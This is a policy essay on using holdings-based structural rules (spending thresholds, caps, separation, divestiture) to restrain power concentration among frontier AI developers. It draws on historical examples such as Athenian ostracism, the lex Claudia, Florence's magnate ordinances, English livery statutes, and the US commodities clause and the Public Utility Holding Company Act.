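# Structural criteria for restricting concentrated control by AI developers

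## Restricting actors for what they hold, not for what they do

A structural criterion restricts a person or organisation for what it holds or controls, such as wealth, market share, computer chips or a large number of users, regardless of how it behaves. A conduct rule restricts a person or organisation for something it has done. For example, a restaurant that bans dogs applies a structural criterion, since it turns away everyone who arrives with a dog, including people whose dogs would have slept under the table. A restaurant that allows dogs but throws out a customer whose dog has bitten a waiter applies a conduct rule.

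American authorities have placed structural restrictions on railways, banks, television networks and telephone companies, as Khan (2019) recounts in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*. The idea has returned in the debate about artificial intelligence, where a few companies have become powerful very quickly. Dario Amodei, who runs one of them, Anthropic, told an interviewer that this concentration of power had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, rules on conduct would do little to prevent it, because companies can gain such power without doing anything wrong.

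### What an AI developer needs

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models, rather than one that only builds products on other people's models. The largest developers work at the "frontier", on the most capable systems of the day. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Much of that money buys compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, or the chips that supply it. Developers also need electricity for the chips. Because both chips and electricity are scarce, regulators could track which companies were scaling up by tracking these resources, at least while progress came mainly from ever larger training runs (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A developer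 also needs data (for the biggest models, text on the scale of most of the internet), researchers and the unpublished methods they guard, and distribution, which means the channels through which a product reaches users, such as apps, default settings, clouds and programming interfaces. Many developers rent their compute from a handful of cloud companies that control most of the supply. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) lists this dependence among the possible sources of lopsided power. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and he began his explanation with the large data centres and frontier models they hold.

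### Marker, threshold and consequence

Every structural rule has a marker, a threshold and a consequence. The marker is the observable fact the rule relies on, such as the assets, users or chips an actor holds. The threshold is the value of the marker at which the restriction begins. The consequence is what the law then does to the actor.

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted sample statutory wording that uses a developer's yearly spending on research and development of general-purpose AI as its marker. The threshold is $1 billion, either spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They left the consequence open and treated the marker and threshold as adjustable. A legislature could pick a different sum, count only spending on compute, or require two markers at once.

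It helps to consider the parts of such a rule separately, because an objection to one is often aimed at the whole rule. Someone who thinks $1 billion is far too low is objecting to the threshold, not to the use of spending as a marker. A crude marker may be tolerable if the consequence is a yearly report but intolerable if it is the forced sale of a company.

Outsiders must also be able to check a marker for it to be usable. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds training compute attractive because it is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and correlates strongly with what a given type of model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less sure that it is easy to measure. They ask, for instance, whether a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point should count twice.

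### How severe the consequence can be

Consequences run from the mild to the drastic:

1. Extra duties. The actor keeps everything and stays in business, and takes on obligations that smaller actors escape, such as testing its products or serving all customers on equal terms.
2. Disqualification from a role. The actor keeps its holdings but may not occupy a certain position, for example a seat on a board or a public office, for as long as it has them.
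3. A cap on holdings. The actor may own shares, licences or chips up to a stated amount and no further.
4. Structural separation, a ban on one company operating in two named lines of business. Khan also describes a looser form, in which the company may stay in both but has to run them through separate affiliates.
5. Divestiture, the forced sale of a business or shareholding.

The order reflects how much the actor loses and how hard the loss would be to reverse. It is approximate, because a cap set below what a company already owns amounts to divestiture, and so does a separation imposed on a company that already runs both businesses.

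The mildest consequence, a duty to test models, also blurs the line between structural criteria and conduct rules. The duty regulates conduct, but it belongs here because it applies only to companies past the threshold. Khan concedes that many antitrust remedies also mix structural and behavioural elements, but she still thinks the difference matters. A duty of equal treatment forbids a platform to favour its own goods over those of other merchants, but the platform still has an incentive to do so. Barring the platform from selling its own goods removes one source of that incentive and leaves the regulator with less to monitor.

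Breaking up dominant firms is a drastic remedy, and the American record with it is discouraging. William Kovacic surveyed the use of the Sherman Act (the federal antitrust law of 1890) for this purpose and found that most students of the subject see a history of costly defeats and inconsequential victories. That record is a warning about suing companies that are already dominant, but it is weaker evidence about rules that would stop a company before it reaches that size, when there is less to break up and the company has fewer resources to fight with.

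### The case for looking at holdings

The main argument for structural rules starts from the fact that outsiders cannot see intentions, and insiders may not be able to either. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two founders of OpenAI, were negotiating with a third, Elon Musk, over control of the company. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do). In an email reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they answered that he might keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had also assured them that his colleagues could always leave, but they rejected this because a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual who left. They wanted a company structured so that nobody could become a dictator, whether or not he wished to. The two had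 their own stake in the negotiation, so the email is poor evidence of what Musk would have done, but it is better evidence that people who worked closely with him could not settle the question from his promises.

Good behaviour doesn't show that someone can be trusted with concentrated power. Someone who plans to abuse power has a strong reason to behave well until nobody can take it away, so until then their record will look the same as an honest person's. Sincere people can also change. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that leaders whose power is secure face no consequences for dropping other people's interests when those become inconvenient.

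Finally, a conduct rule works after the event, so it presupposes that somebody can still enforce it. That may not hold under extreme AI-driven power concentration, which Stead and Hobbs define as involving an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. According to 80,000 Hours, one reason to take this possibility seriously is that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if AI systems replaced workers and soldiers. This is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, and the argument for AI rules depends on it much more than an argument for supermarket rules would.

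American judges reached a similar position from more ordinary premises. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (*Alcoa*, 1945), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit considered sparing monopolists who had run their business as well as anyone could. It reasoned that this would require constant supervision, which courts cannot provide, and that Congress had not distinguished "good trusts" from "bad" ones. Three years later, Justice William O. Douglas wrote in his dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Columbia Steel Co.* that it was irrelevant whether the few men who controlled steel were respectable and social-minded. He worried that they could use their power "with lightning speed". *Alcoa* does not adopt a purely structural test, however. The Second Circuit allowed that the law might leave a company alone if it had a monopoly thrust upon it or was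 the last survivor through sheer skill. It ruled against Alcoa because of the company's conduct, since it had kept adding capacity before any newcomer could enter.

### Rules that catch the wrong people

The main argument against structural rules is that they burden harmless actors and miss dangerous ones who lack the trait the rule targets. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the standard terms. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it omits cases its purpose would reach. "No dogs allowed" is over-inclusive because it bars a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it allows bears and pigs. A minimum driving age of sixteen also has both faults, since some fifteen-year-olds drive responsibly and many adults do not.

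Schauer argues that even a well-drafted rule will fit some cases badly, because rules generalise. It counts as a rule only to the extent that officials follow it in those cases too. If a waiter may judge each dog on its merits, a restaurant's "no dogs" sign is only a rule of thumb. Structural criteria are attractive because officials don't have to judge anyone's character, but every exception for a deserving case makes them do so again.

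Over-inclusion looks worst when actors meet the criterion by doing well. As the Second Circuit wrote, the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". The public also loses if a company holds back a better product to stay under a threshold.

A 2024 California bill shows how a marker can be under-inclusive. The bill, which the governor vetoed that September, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the bill would almost certainly have missed it. The threshold would also have become over-inclusive over time, as computing got cheaper and more and more ordinary models passed it. Since the law uses proxies constantly, Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep a marker but apply it to the company instead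 of the model, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. This seems right, though a marker based on company spending would also miss some cases, such as a thief who copies a finished model and spends almost nothing on research.

Restricting one actor may also strengthen another whom the rule does not cover. 80,000 Hours gives the example that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

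### Letting the actor prove otherwise

A rebuttable presumption is a softer form of structural rule, in which a conclusion follows from a marker unless the actor proves otherwise. A restaurant owner might presume that every dog is a nuisance but admit any dog whose owner shows that it is a trained guide dog. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the best information.

In Alcoa, the Second Circuit said the government had gone far enough once it proved a monopoly, and that if restraint in using the power was an excuse, the company had to prove the restraint. That presumption would let a well-behaved monopolist escape liability. A few lines later the judges rejected it, saying that restraint was no excuse, so a monopolist would be liable however well it behaved.

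Letting actors with the marker prove they should be exempt corrects only over-inclusion, because a dangerous actor without the marker never has to prove anything. Reaching that actor requires widening the rule, and Schauer observes that an official who extends a dog ban to bears seems to claim more authority than one who exempts a guide dog. The value of exemptions also depends on what proof the law accepts. If a clean record is enough, an actor that waits to abuse its power escapes the restriction, and the rule loses its intended advantage over a conduct rule. Proof about the power itself, such as evidence that customers can and do leave, is much harder to fake through good behavior.

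### An invented example

Let p be the chance that a powerful actor abuses its position, H the harm if it does, d the chance that somebody detects the abuse, and r the chance that the power can still be reversed. Under a conduct rule, the harm stands unless somebody detects the abuse and reverses the power, so the expected loss is pH(1 − dr). A structural rule prevents abuse by every actor that has the marker but misses the share m of abusers that lack it. It also imposes a loss c on harmless actors, whether or not anyone would have misbehaved, so the expected loss is pHm + c. The structural rule does better when pHm + c is less than pH(1 − dr).

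Take p = 0.05, H = 1000, d = 0.6, m = 0.3 and c = 20. Then pH is 50.

| Chance of reversal (r) | Loss under the conduct rule | Loss under the structural rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 × (1 − 0.48) = 26 | 50 × 0.3 + 20 = 35 |
| 0.2 | 50 × (1 − 0.12) = 44 | 50 × 0.3 + 20 = 35 |

The conduct rule does better only when power is easy enough to take back, with the break-even at r = 0.5. At r = 0.2, the loss is still 40 even with perfect detection (d = 1), because catching an abuser achieves little if nobody can remove him.

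The structural rule's lead at r = 0.2 also disappears if the marker misses about half of the abusers instead of three in ten, or if the chance of abuse is below roughly 3.4 per cent, because the burden on harmless actors then outweighs the harm avoided. Much of the disagreement over AI developers concerns the values of p and r, which no one has measured. 80,000 Hours, which considers the danger serious, grants that AI may turn out less powerful than feared, that any developer's lead may be temporary, and that existing institutions may cope.

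The formulas also ignore that the threat of punishment deters some abuse. This favours the conduct rule, though the threat should least deter actors who expect to be out of reach. Abuse discovered late is usually harder to undo, whereas the model treats detection and reversal as independent. A legislature can also adopt both rules. If the conduct rule applies to the abusers whom the marker misses, the combined loss at r = 0.2 falls to 33.2, slightly less than under the structural rule alone. At r = 0.8 the combined loss is 27.8, and the conduct rule alone still gives a slightly smaller loss.

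The value of c depends heavily on the consequence chosen. Extra duties might lower it from 20 to 5, and the structural rule would then do better even at r = 0.8, with 20 against 26. But this assumes that duties would stop as much abuse as a ban or a forced sale, which they probably would not.

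## Wealth, friends and retainers in city-states and kingdoms (487 BC–1507)

Lawmakers restricted people for their wealth and followers long before large companies existed. The best-known early case is ostracism, which let the citizens of Athens exile one man a year without accusing him of anything. The statesman Cleisthenes introduced the law near the end of the sixth century BC, after the city expelled a family of tyrants, and the Athenians first used it about twenty years later.

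Aristotle gave the classic explanation in *Politics*. Democracies aim above all at equality, he wrote, so they banish for a time anyone who stands out too far "through their wealth, or the number of their friends", or through some other kind of influence. The person's behaviour is irrelevant. Aristotle compares the practice to a shipbuilder refusing to let one part of a vessel grow too large, and to a chorus-master turning away a singer who would spoil the choir by being better than all the others.

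Aristotle found "a kind of political justice" in ostracism and noted that good and bad governments alike used it. But he considered it a second-best remedy, because a wise legislator would design the state from the start so that nobody became too powerful. He also complained that cities had used ostracism for factional ends. He made an exception for a person of outstanding virtue, whom he thought citizens should obey as a king rather than expel or rule. This exception is awkward because somebody has to decide who is virtuous enough.

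### The procedure

Philochorus, an Athenian historian of the third century BC, left a detailed description of ostracism, which CSUN (California State University, Northridge) publishes in translation with other ancient accounts. Once a year the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If a majority agreed, citizens gathered about two months later in the agora, the main square, which officials had fenced off, leaving ten entrances. Each voter scratched a name on a potsherd, or *ostrakon*, and handed it in face down. The man named on the most sherds had ten days to settle his affairs before leaving for ten years. He kept his property and the income from it, and regained all his rights when he came back. Salamanca (2023) points out in *Pruning of the People* that nobody made a formal accusation or a speech in his defence.

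The vote also required 6,000 sherds. The biographer Plutarch took this to be the total needed for a valid vote, while the lexicographer Pollux thought that one man had to receive them all. Kirshner (2016), in *Legitimate Opposition, Ostracism, and the Law of Democracy in Ancient Athens*, reports that most scholars now favour Plutarch's version. On that reading, a man could be exiled with 2,000 of 6,000 sherds if the rest were split among other men.

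### What the voters were judging

The ostracism law specified the consequence precisely but let each voter choose the criterion for imposing it. Diodorus, a historian writing some four centuries later, reports that citizens were to name the man with the greatest power to destroy the democracy. Even if he is right, no official could have enforced that criterion, since voters did not have to give a reason and could keep their choice secret.

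The Athenians seem to have changed how they used ostracism early on. According to *The Athenian Constitution*, written by Aristotle or one of his followers, they spent three years ostracising friends of the former tyrants, then began to remove anyone who seemed "more powerful than was expedient".

Kirshner argues that ostracism nevertheless had a consistent idea behind it, as an antimonopoly rule for politics. He notes that Athens left many known opponents of democracy alone, yet exiled Themistocles, who had helped the common people gain power but had also built up a great fortune. It also exiled Cimon, a rich aristocrat with close ties to the rival city of Sparta. Cimon fed anyone from his home district who came to his door, and left his estates unfenced so that people could take the fruit. Pericles could not afford such generosity. He dominated Athens for years and never lost an ostracism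 vote. Kirshner's explanation is that Pericles had to keep persuading the citizens to maintain his influence, whereas Cimon had money and foreign friends whatever the citizens thought of him.

On this reading, the criterion was power that the people could not withdraw, which is a better guide to danger than wealth or fame alone. However, no Athenian law stated this criterion, and so few cases are well documented that other criteria would probably fit them equally well.

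The surviving sherds only partly support Kirshner. Some voters added a reason to the name, and Salamanca reports that political charges, such as treason or sympathy with Persia, are the most common. But others complained of Megacles's adultery or accused Cimon of incest with his sister, and some cast sherds against hunger. She adds that the banishments do not reliably match how much power politicians held. Kirshner accepts that motives were mixed, but replies that this does not establish what ostracism was for, just as a prosecutor's weak case does not show that the law gave prosecutors discretion so that they could pursue the innocent. That is a fair point about purpose, but anyone thinking of copying ostracism would care at least as much about how people used it.

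Salamanca calls Aristotle's account "truncated" because it focuses on the expulsion. She argues that the Athenians also wanted to reform the exile, whom they expected to return, and to renew their own commitment to democracy by voting together in the agora. When the Persian king Xerxes advanced on Greece around 480 BC, the Athenians did recall all their exiles, and several took up military commands. The evidence that exile reformed anyone is weaker. Salamanca cites Andocides, who told the Athenians that an earlier exile had taught him self-control, but he was pleading with them not to expel him again.

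### The exile of Hyperbolus

The lack of a written criterion mattered most in the last ostracism, held between 417 and 415 BC. Plutarch's *Life of Nicias* describes a feud between Nicias, who was rich, aloof and supported by older men who wanted peace, and Alcibiades, the favourite of younger men who wanted war. The feud became so bitter that the city turned to ostracism, and one of the two seemed certain to be exiled. A third politician, Hyperbolus, encouraged the quarrel because he expected to be a match for whichever of them remained, and he thought he was too disreputable to be ostracised himself. Nicias and Alcibiades met in secret, combined their factions and got Hyperbolus exiled instead. Plutarch's *Life of Alcibiades* also records a version in which Alcibiades joined forces with a man called Phaeax instead of Nicias.

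Suppose that 2,800 of 6,000 voters support Nicias and plan to write "Alcibiades", 2,600 support Alcibiades and plan to write "Nicias", and 600 plan to write other names. Alcibiades would be ostracized. But if both leaders tell their followers to write "Hyperbolus" instead, Hyperbolus could receive 5,400 sherds, even if hardly anyone considers him the most dangerous man in Athens. The two most powerful politicians could thus use ostracism, which was meant to restrain powerful men, to remove a weaker politician.

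Plutarch writes that the result amused people at first, but that they later felt it had degraded ostracism. They never exiled anyone that way again, though Kirshner notes that they kept voting on whether to hold an ostracism.

The historian Marek Węcowski, whose work Salamanca discusses, thinks ostracism was valuable mainly as a threat. No politician could predict the result of a vote, so leading men had a reason to compromise before one was held. If he is right, the number of exiles understates what the law achieved. But the same incentive could also produce a pact like the one against Hyperbolus, so the benefit depended on what the leading men agreed to do.

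### Proposals to revive ostracism

Benjamin Constant, a French liberal thinker, attacked an attempt to introduce ostracism in France in 1802. As Salamanca recounts, he held that nobody has the right to exile a citizen unless a regular court has convicted him under a law that names exile as the penalty. This objection applies to some degree to every structural criterion, since each imposes a loss on people whom no court has convicted. The objection is stronger when the loss is worse, and the men Constant described, torn from their wives, children and trades, lost far more than someone who has to sell a few ships.

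Modern proposals therefore leave out the exile. The political theorist Anthoula Malkopoulou has suggested a "neo-ostracism", which Alexandru Volacu develops in Justice Everywhere's *Should we revive the ancient practice of ostracism?* In his version, voters could bar a politician from standing for office for a limited period. Votes would take place at fixed intervals, require a high turnout or a supermajority, and bar only a few people at a time. One argument for limiting the number comes from the ancient Greek city of Syracuse, where a similar practice, petalism, allowed any number of exiles in one round, and citizens soon began to avoid public life altogether.

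Malkopoulou would rather trust voters with this power than judges, who are not accountable to the public. Volacu adds that the risk of a ban might discourage politicians from taking extreme positions. His main worry is that a large majority could use the vote against the advocates of an unpopular minority. A supermajority requirement would offer little protection if most citizens shared the prejudice.

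Malkopoulou would restrict parties and candidates that reject democratic principles, endorse violence or threaten minorities. Her criteria are beliefs and actions, whereas the Athenians, as Kirshner describes them, restricted people for the power they held. Volacu briefly mentions a broader version that could also ban political donations or the ownership of media companies. This is closer to a structural restriction, and Ukraine's register of oligarchs has a similar aim but uses written criteria instead of a popular vote.

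### Rome: the capacity of a ship

A written criterion would have protected Hyperbolus, because anyone who does not meet it is safe however many enemies he has. But powerful people can also see from it exactly what they need to change to avoid meeting it.

The Roman *lex Claudia* of 218 BC is an early example. According to Townshend's summary in *lex Claudia, 218 BCE* (2017), the law barred senators and their sons from owning seagoing ships that could carry more than 300 amphorae, or nearly 8,000 litres. The marker combined rank with ship size, and the consequence was a cap on what a man could own. The law also came close to structural separation, since it kept the families that governed Rome out of large-scale sea trade.

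The historian Livy is the only ancient author who discusses the law, and he wrote about two centuries after it passed. He explains that a ship of the permitted size was enough to carry the crops from a senator's own land. He adds, in the translation Wolny quotes, that "all money-making was held unseemly in a senator". It is hard to tell from so little evidence whether the law's supporters cared more about the dignity of senators or about their power. Livy reports that the nobles resented Gaius Flaminius, the one senator who backed the law, and that ordinary Romans rewarded him with a second consulship, the highest yearly office.

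As Livy describes it, the limit applied to each ship, so a senator could apparently have owned many smaller ones. A more serious weakness was that the law restricted ownership, and a man can profit from a ship or control it without owning it. Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder* describes how Cato, a senator with a reputation for strict morals, lent money to merchants on condition that they formed a company. Once there were fifty partners and fifty ships, he took a single share and had a freed slave named Quintio represent him and travel with the merchants. Plutarch presents this as a way of spreading risk and does not mention the *lex Claudia*, so it is only an inference that Cato wanted to get round the law. But the arrangement would have served that purpose well, since the law named senators and their sons but not their freedmen. In 70 BC the orator Cicero dismissed the laws against senators'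 ships as old and dead.

### Florence: a knight in the family

In 1293 the guild-led government of Florence issued the Ordinances of Justice against the magnates, powerful families whose armed members fought feuds in the streets and intimidated their neighbours. The Ordinances barred these families from the priorate, the small committee that ran the city, and from other leading offices. Magnates also had to deposit money as security for good behaviour and faced heavier penalties than other people for violence against non-magnates.

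Florence classed a family as magnates if one of its members had been a knight within the past twenty years, or if public opinion regarded it as noble or powerful. The first test was easy to check. The second let the city include a dangerous family that had no knights, but it shared a problem with ostracism, because what counts as public opinion depends on who is asked. The authorities drew up lists of families to settle which ones counted.

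Knighthood was also a poor guide to power in a city of bankers and merchants. The first test covered a knight's poor cousin but not a rich trading family without a title, which could hold office and build up a following. In principle, a family could also escape it by accepting no more knighthoods and waiting twenty years.

Other routes soon opened. The Ordinances at first required priors to practise a trade, but in 1295 the city began to accept guild enrolment alone. This helped men of leisure who were not on the magnate lists. In the fourteenth century, magnates could petition the government to reclassify them as *popolani*, or ordinary citizens. Some had to break with their relatives and take a new surname and coat of arms. One branch of the Tornaquinci, for instance, became the Popoleschi.

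Reclassification had a purpose, since a man who abandoned his armed relatives had given up part of what made him dangerous. But the government could also punish an ordinary family by declaring its members magnates. Once the ruling faction could move families on and off the list, the criterion no longer protected the faction's opponents.

### England: counting a lord's followers

English lords gave badges or uniforms, known as livery, and often a fee to men outside their households. In return, these retainers rode with the lord, fought for him and sometimes frightened juries on his behalf. An ordinance of 1390 limited who could give or receive livery. A statute of 1468 prohibited retaining anyone except household servants, officers and legal advisers, with a fine of £5 per man per month. But it made an exception for "lawful service", which could cover almost any follower if his lord chose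 the wording carefully. Parliament left that exception out of a new statute in 1504.

The marker was now close to a headcount of dependants, and the threshold was one man outside the permitted categories. The Crown did not have to prove that the followers had threatened or hurt anyone. Retaining them was the offence, so the statute also resembles a conduct rule, but it targeted a lord's capacity for violence rather than his use of it.

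In 1507 the Crown applied the statute to George Neville, Lord Bergavenny, whom Henry VII already distrusted. He had unlawfully retained 471 men for 30 months, at £5 a man a month:

471 × 30 × £5 = £70,650

The fine was more than half of the king's income in a typical year. Because it rose with both the number of men and the length of time, a lord who kept a large following for years could owe more than he would ever own. Henry settled for £5,000 in instalments, about 7 per cent of the total. The statute set out exactly how to calculate the fine, but since nobody could pay a fine that large, what a lord actually owed depended on how much the king was willing to accept.

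The king also decided who had to obey the 1504 statute, which exempted men who held a royal licence to raise followers for his service. Henry had no standing army and needed lords and officials to supply soldiers, but the licences also let him limit retinues to men he trusted. Sir Thomas Lovell, one of his closest ministers, had a licensed retinue of more than 1,300 men within a few years, nearly three times as many as Bergavenny.

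Because of the licences, the law concentrated control over private armies in the Crown instead of reducing private armies in general. The king could withdraw a licence, which gave its holder a strong reason to stay loyal to him. This was probably an advantage for Henry, and many of his subjects may have welcomed it after decades of civil war, but the law did nothing to limit the king, who was the most powerful man in the country.

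### Machiavelli's gentlemen and McCormick's assembly

About ten years after the Bergavenny case, Niccolò Machiavelli, a former official of the Florentine republic, argued in his *Discourses on Livy* (book I, chapter 55) that some kinds of wealth were incompatible with a republic. He defined gentlemen as people who live in idleness on the income from their estates, and thought those who also held castles and had subjects who obeyed them were even worse. He blamed such men for the absence of republics in Naples, the Romagna and Lombardy, and thought Florence, Siena and Lucca had stayed republics partly because Tuscany had few gentlemen and no lords with castles.

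Venice was a republic in which only gentlemen could hold office, but Machiavelli did not consider it a counterexample because they were gentlemen more in name than in fact. Their wealth came mainly from trade, and none of them had castles or jurisdiction over other people. His test was therefore whether a man's wealth came with people who had to obey him, which fits Cimon and Bergavenny better than a test of wealth alone. His remedy was much less useful. He wrote that anyone who wanted to found a republic where there were many gentlemen would first have to eliminate them all.

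The political theorist John McCormick draws on Machiavelli for a far milder restriction. His *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) proposes adding a People's Tribunate to the American constitution. A lottery would select 51 citizens to serve for one year, excluding the wealthiest tenth of households and people with long careers in high office. During that year, the tribunes could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. They could also call a national referendum and begin impeachment proceedings against officials. McCormick models the body on the Roman tribunate, which excluded patricians, the members of Rome's old noble families.

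One objection is that the proposal denies equal citizenship. A democracy is supposed to count all citizens equally, whatever they own, but this body would exclude millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Many of them, such as a retired couple whose house has risen in value, would have no unusual influence. A state allowed to exclude the rich from an office because of their class might also find reasons to exclude other groups.

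McCormick replies that giving everyone the same legal rights does not make them politically equal. Rich people find it easier to run for office, fund campaigns and gain access to officials, so institutions that are formally open to all tend to favour them. A body reserved for everyone else would offset part of that advantage. The wealthy would keep their votes and could still stand for Congress or the presidency.

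This reply is fairly convincing for one body with limited powers that sits alongside others. It would be a much weaker defence of the Florentine rule, which kept whole families out of the city's main offices. It also does not answer the complaint about the retired couple, but a higher threshold, such as the richest 1 per cent, would exclude fewer harmless people while still covering those with the most money to spend on politics. Excluded billionaires could still pay for advertising around a referendum the tribunes had called, but because of the lottery they would not know in advance which 51 people to court.

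## American separation laws and the court tests they faced (1906–1970, with later rulings)

Cato could profit from ships without owning them, and American railway companies later profited from coal in much the same way. In 1906, 1935 and 1956, Congress passed laws that limited what railways, utilities and banks could own alongside their main business, whether or not they had misused those holdings. Applying each law required deciding how much of a stake in another company counts as holding it, which the Roman law had left open.

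### Railways that owned the coal

At the start of the twentieth century, almost all American anthracite, a hard coal, came from north-eastern Pennsylvania, and the railways that carried it also mined most of it. According to figures the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.* (1909), total output in 1905 was about 61 million tons. The railways in the case carried roughly four-fifths of it out of the state, and they or their subsidiaries had mined 70 to 75 per cent of what they carried. The same groups therefore both mined and carried 56 to 60 per cent of the country's anthracite.

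An independent mine owner had to send his coal to market on a competitor's trains. Federal law already required railways to treat all shippers alike, but a railway could charge its own coal company the full published rate and return the money in another way. Justice John Clarke described one way of doing this in *United States v. Reading Co.* (1920). The Reading group's coal company owed its parent more than $68 million, on terms no independent mine could get. By 1913 it had paid over $30 million less in interest than it would have at 4 per cent a year.

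In 1906 Congress tried to remove railways' temptation to favor their own goods. The commodities clause barred a railway from carrying goods to another state if it had mined or made them, owned any part of them, or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in them. Any interest in the cargo, however small, triggered the ban. The clause exempted timber and any supplies for the railway's own use. For a company whose mines depended on its own tracks, the ban came close to structural separation.

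Railways had until May 1908 to comply, and the government then sued the coal carriers. It argued that the clause covered coal from any company in which a railway held shares, however few, so the railways had to sell their coal businesses. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a shareholder does not legally own the company's goods, so a railway with shares in a mining company has no legal interest in the coal. The Senate had also voted down two amendments that would have covered shareholdings. The Court added that the government's reading would raise serious doubts about Congress's power to pass the clause. It even let a railway carry coal from its own mines, provided the railway had sold the coal in good faith before the journey began.

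The ruling set out how railways could reorganise, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad Company* (1915) describes how one did so. The railroad set up a coal company and paid its own shareholders a dividend of $13.6 million, which covered the price of shares in the new company. Ninety-nine per cent of the shareholders bought shares, and the railroad's vice-president became the coal company's president. The railroad then sold the coal company nearly all its coal at the mouth of the mine, with the price of the main grades fixed at 65 per cent of the New York price, and immediately took the coal back as carrier. On paper, the only coal of its own that the railroad carried was fuel for its engines.

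The Court ruled the arrangement unlawful. It considered whether the same people managed both companies and whether the contract left the buyer free to trade with others, and it held that shareholdings did not decide the matter. In *United States v. Lehigh Valley Railroad Company*, Chief Justice Edward White (1911) had already ruled that a railway could not use its shares to run a mining company as part of itself.

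In the Reading case, a parent company owned all the shares of both a railway and a coal company. The lower court found no breach of the clause, partly because the railway held no coal shares. Clarke reasoned that, because the same officers and directors ran all three companies, the coal came from the same "authority" as the trains, and he ordered the group to break up. He also noted that the group's founders had chosen this structure to get round Pennsylvania's constitution, which banned carriers from mining goods for transport on their own lines.

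The U.S. Supreme Court later retreated, holding in *United States v. Elgin, Joliet & Eastern Railway Co.* (1936) that a parent company could own every share of both a railway and a manufacturer without breaking the clause by that fact alone. In *United States v. South Buffalo Ry. Co.* (1948), Bethlehem Steel similarly owned both a steelworks near Buffalo and the short railway that linked it and 27 unrelated businesses to the main lines. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the majority, admitted that the Court might not approve the Elgin rule if the question were new. But a Senate committee had dropped a proposal to cover subsidiaries, calling the rewritten clause "far too drastic", so he left any change to Congress. Four dissenting justices replied that the committee had objected to a different part of the proposal, one that would have extended the clause to ships, pipelines and lorries.

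Jackson also had a practical worry about forcing a sale. The steelworks supplied about 70 per cent of the railway's revenue, and on the government's reading of the law no other shipper could own the line either, so it was hard to see who would buy it. A forced sale also does little good if the business still depends on its former owner.

After South Buffalo, a parent company could hold the power to favour a subsidiary without breaking the law, as long as it did not use that power. The clause had started as a structural criterion, but judges now had to examine how closely a railway and its sister company worked together, and owners could prepare for this scrutiny by keeping separate books and directors. Bethlehem had put several Buffalo citizens on the railway's board, though Jackson wrote that he was not naive enough to expect them to act against Bethlehem. The *ICC Termination Act of 1995*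 abolished what remained of the clause. Its underlying idea that a carrier should not compete with its own customers returned in the 2020s, in bills to separate online platforms from the products they sell.

### Utilities and the 10 per cent test

Congress took shareholdings much more seriously in 1935. At the time, a few holding companies, which exist mainly to own shares in other companies, controlled most of the country's electricity and gas suppliers, often with little money of their own.

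Suppose a utility is worth $100 million, and it and every company above it raise half their money from bonds and half from voting shares. If half the voting shares are enough for control, a holding company can control the utility with $25 million. A second company can control the first with $6.25 million, and a third can control the second with about $1.6 million, which gives it control of a utility worth 64 times its investment.

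Control of this kind was profitable because the companies at the top could sell services to the utilities below them at inflated prices, which customers paid through their bills. State regulators struggled to check contracts that crossed state lines. Congress listed these abuses at the start of the *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, but the Act covered companies whether or not they had committed any of them.

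The Act identified holding companies mainly by voting power. Any company that owned, controlled or could vote 10 per cent of a utility's voting shares was presumed to be a holding company, and so was any company with 10 per cent of a holding company. A company could rebut this presumption by applying to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, and showing that it neither controlled the utility nor had a "controlling influence" over its management, alone or with others. A company that applied in good faith was exempt while the SEC considered its application. Below 10 per cent, a company counted as a holding company only if the SEC found, after a hearing, that it had a controlling influence. A separate 5 per cent test identified "affiliates", whose dealings with a utility might not be at arm's length.

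A holding company had to register, and it needed the SEC's approval to issue securities or buy utility assets. It could not borrow from its own subsidiaries. Section 11, which the industry called the "death sentence", generally confined each group to one integrated system in a single area, along with businesses closely related to running it. The section also allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above a utility, which ruled out tall pyramids like the one in the example. The aim, as Burns (1938) told the American Bar Association in *Simplification of Holding Company Systems*, was to reorganize the industry into simple systems with no corporate ties to one another.

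Utility executives announced a court challenge 17 days after the Act passed, according to the SEC Historical Society. The government chose to defend a less threatening part of the Act first. The SEC also moved slowly, and when it asked for reorganisation plans, most companies chose the easiest reading of section 11 for themselves, Time reported. The Supreme Court upheld the main parts of section 11 in two 1946 cases.

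The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. The drop includes companies that merged or sold enough to qualify for an exemption, as well as those that dissolved. Even so, no other statute in this section changed an industry so much. This was partly because Congress included indirect holdings in its definition of a holding company, so a company could not escape the law by placing another company in between. It also helped that a regulator could order a whole group to reorganise instead of suing over one arrangement at a time.

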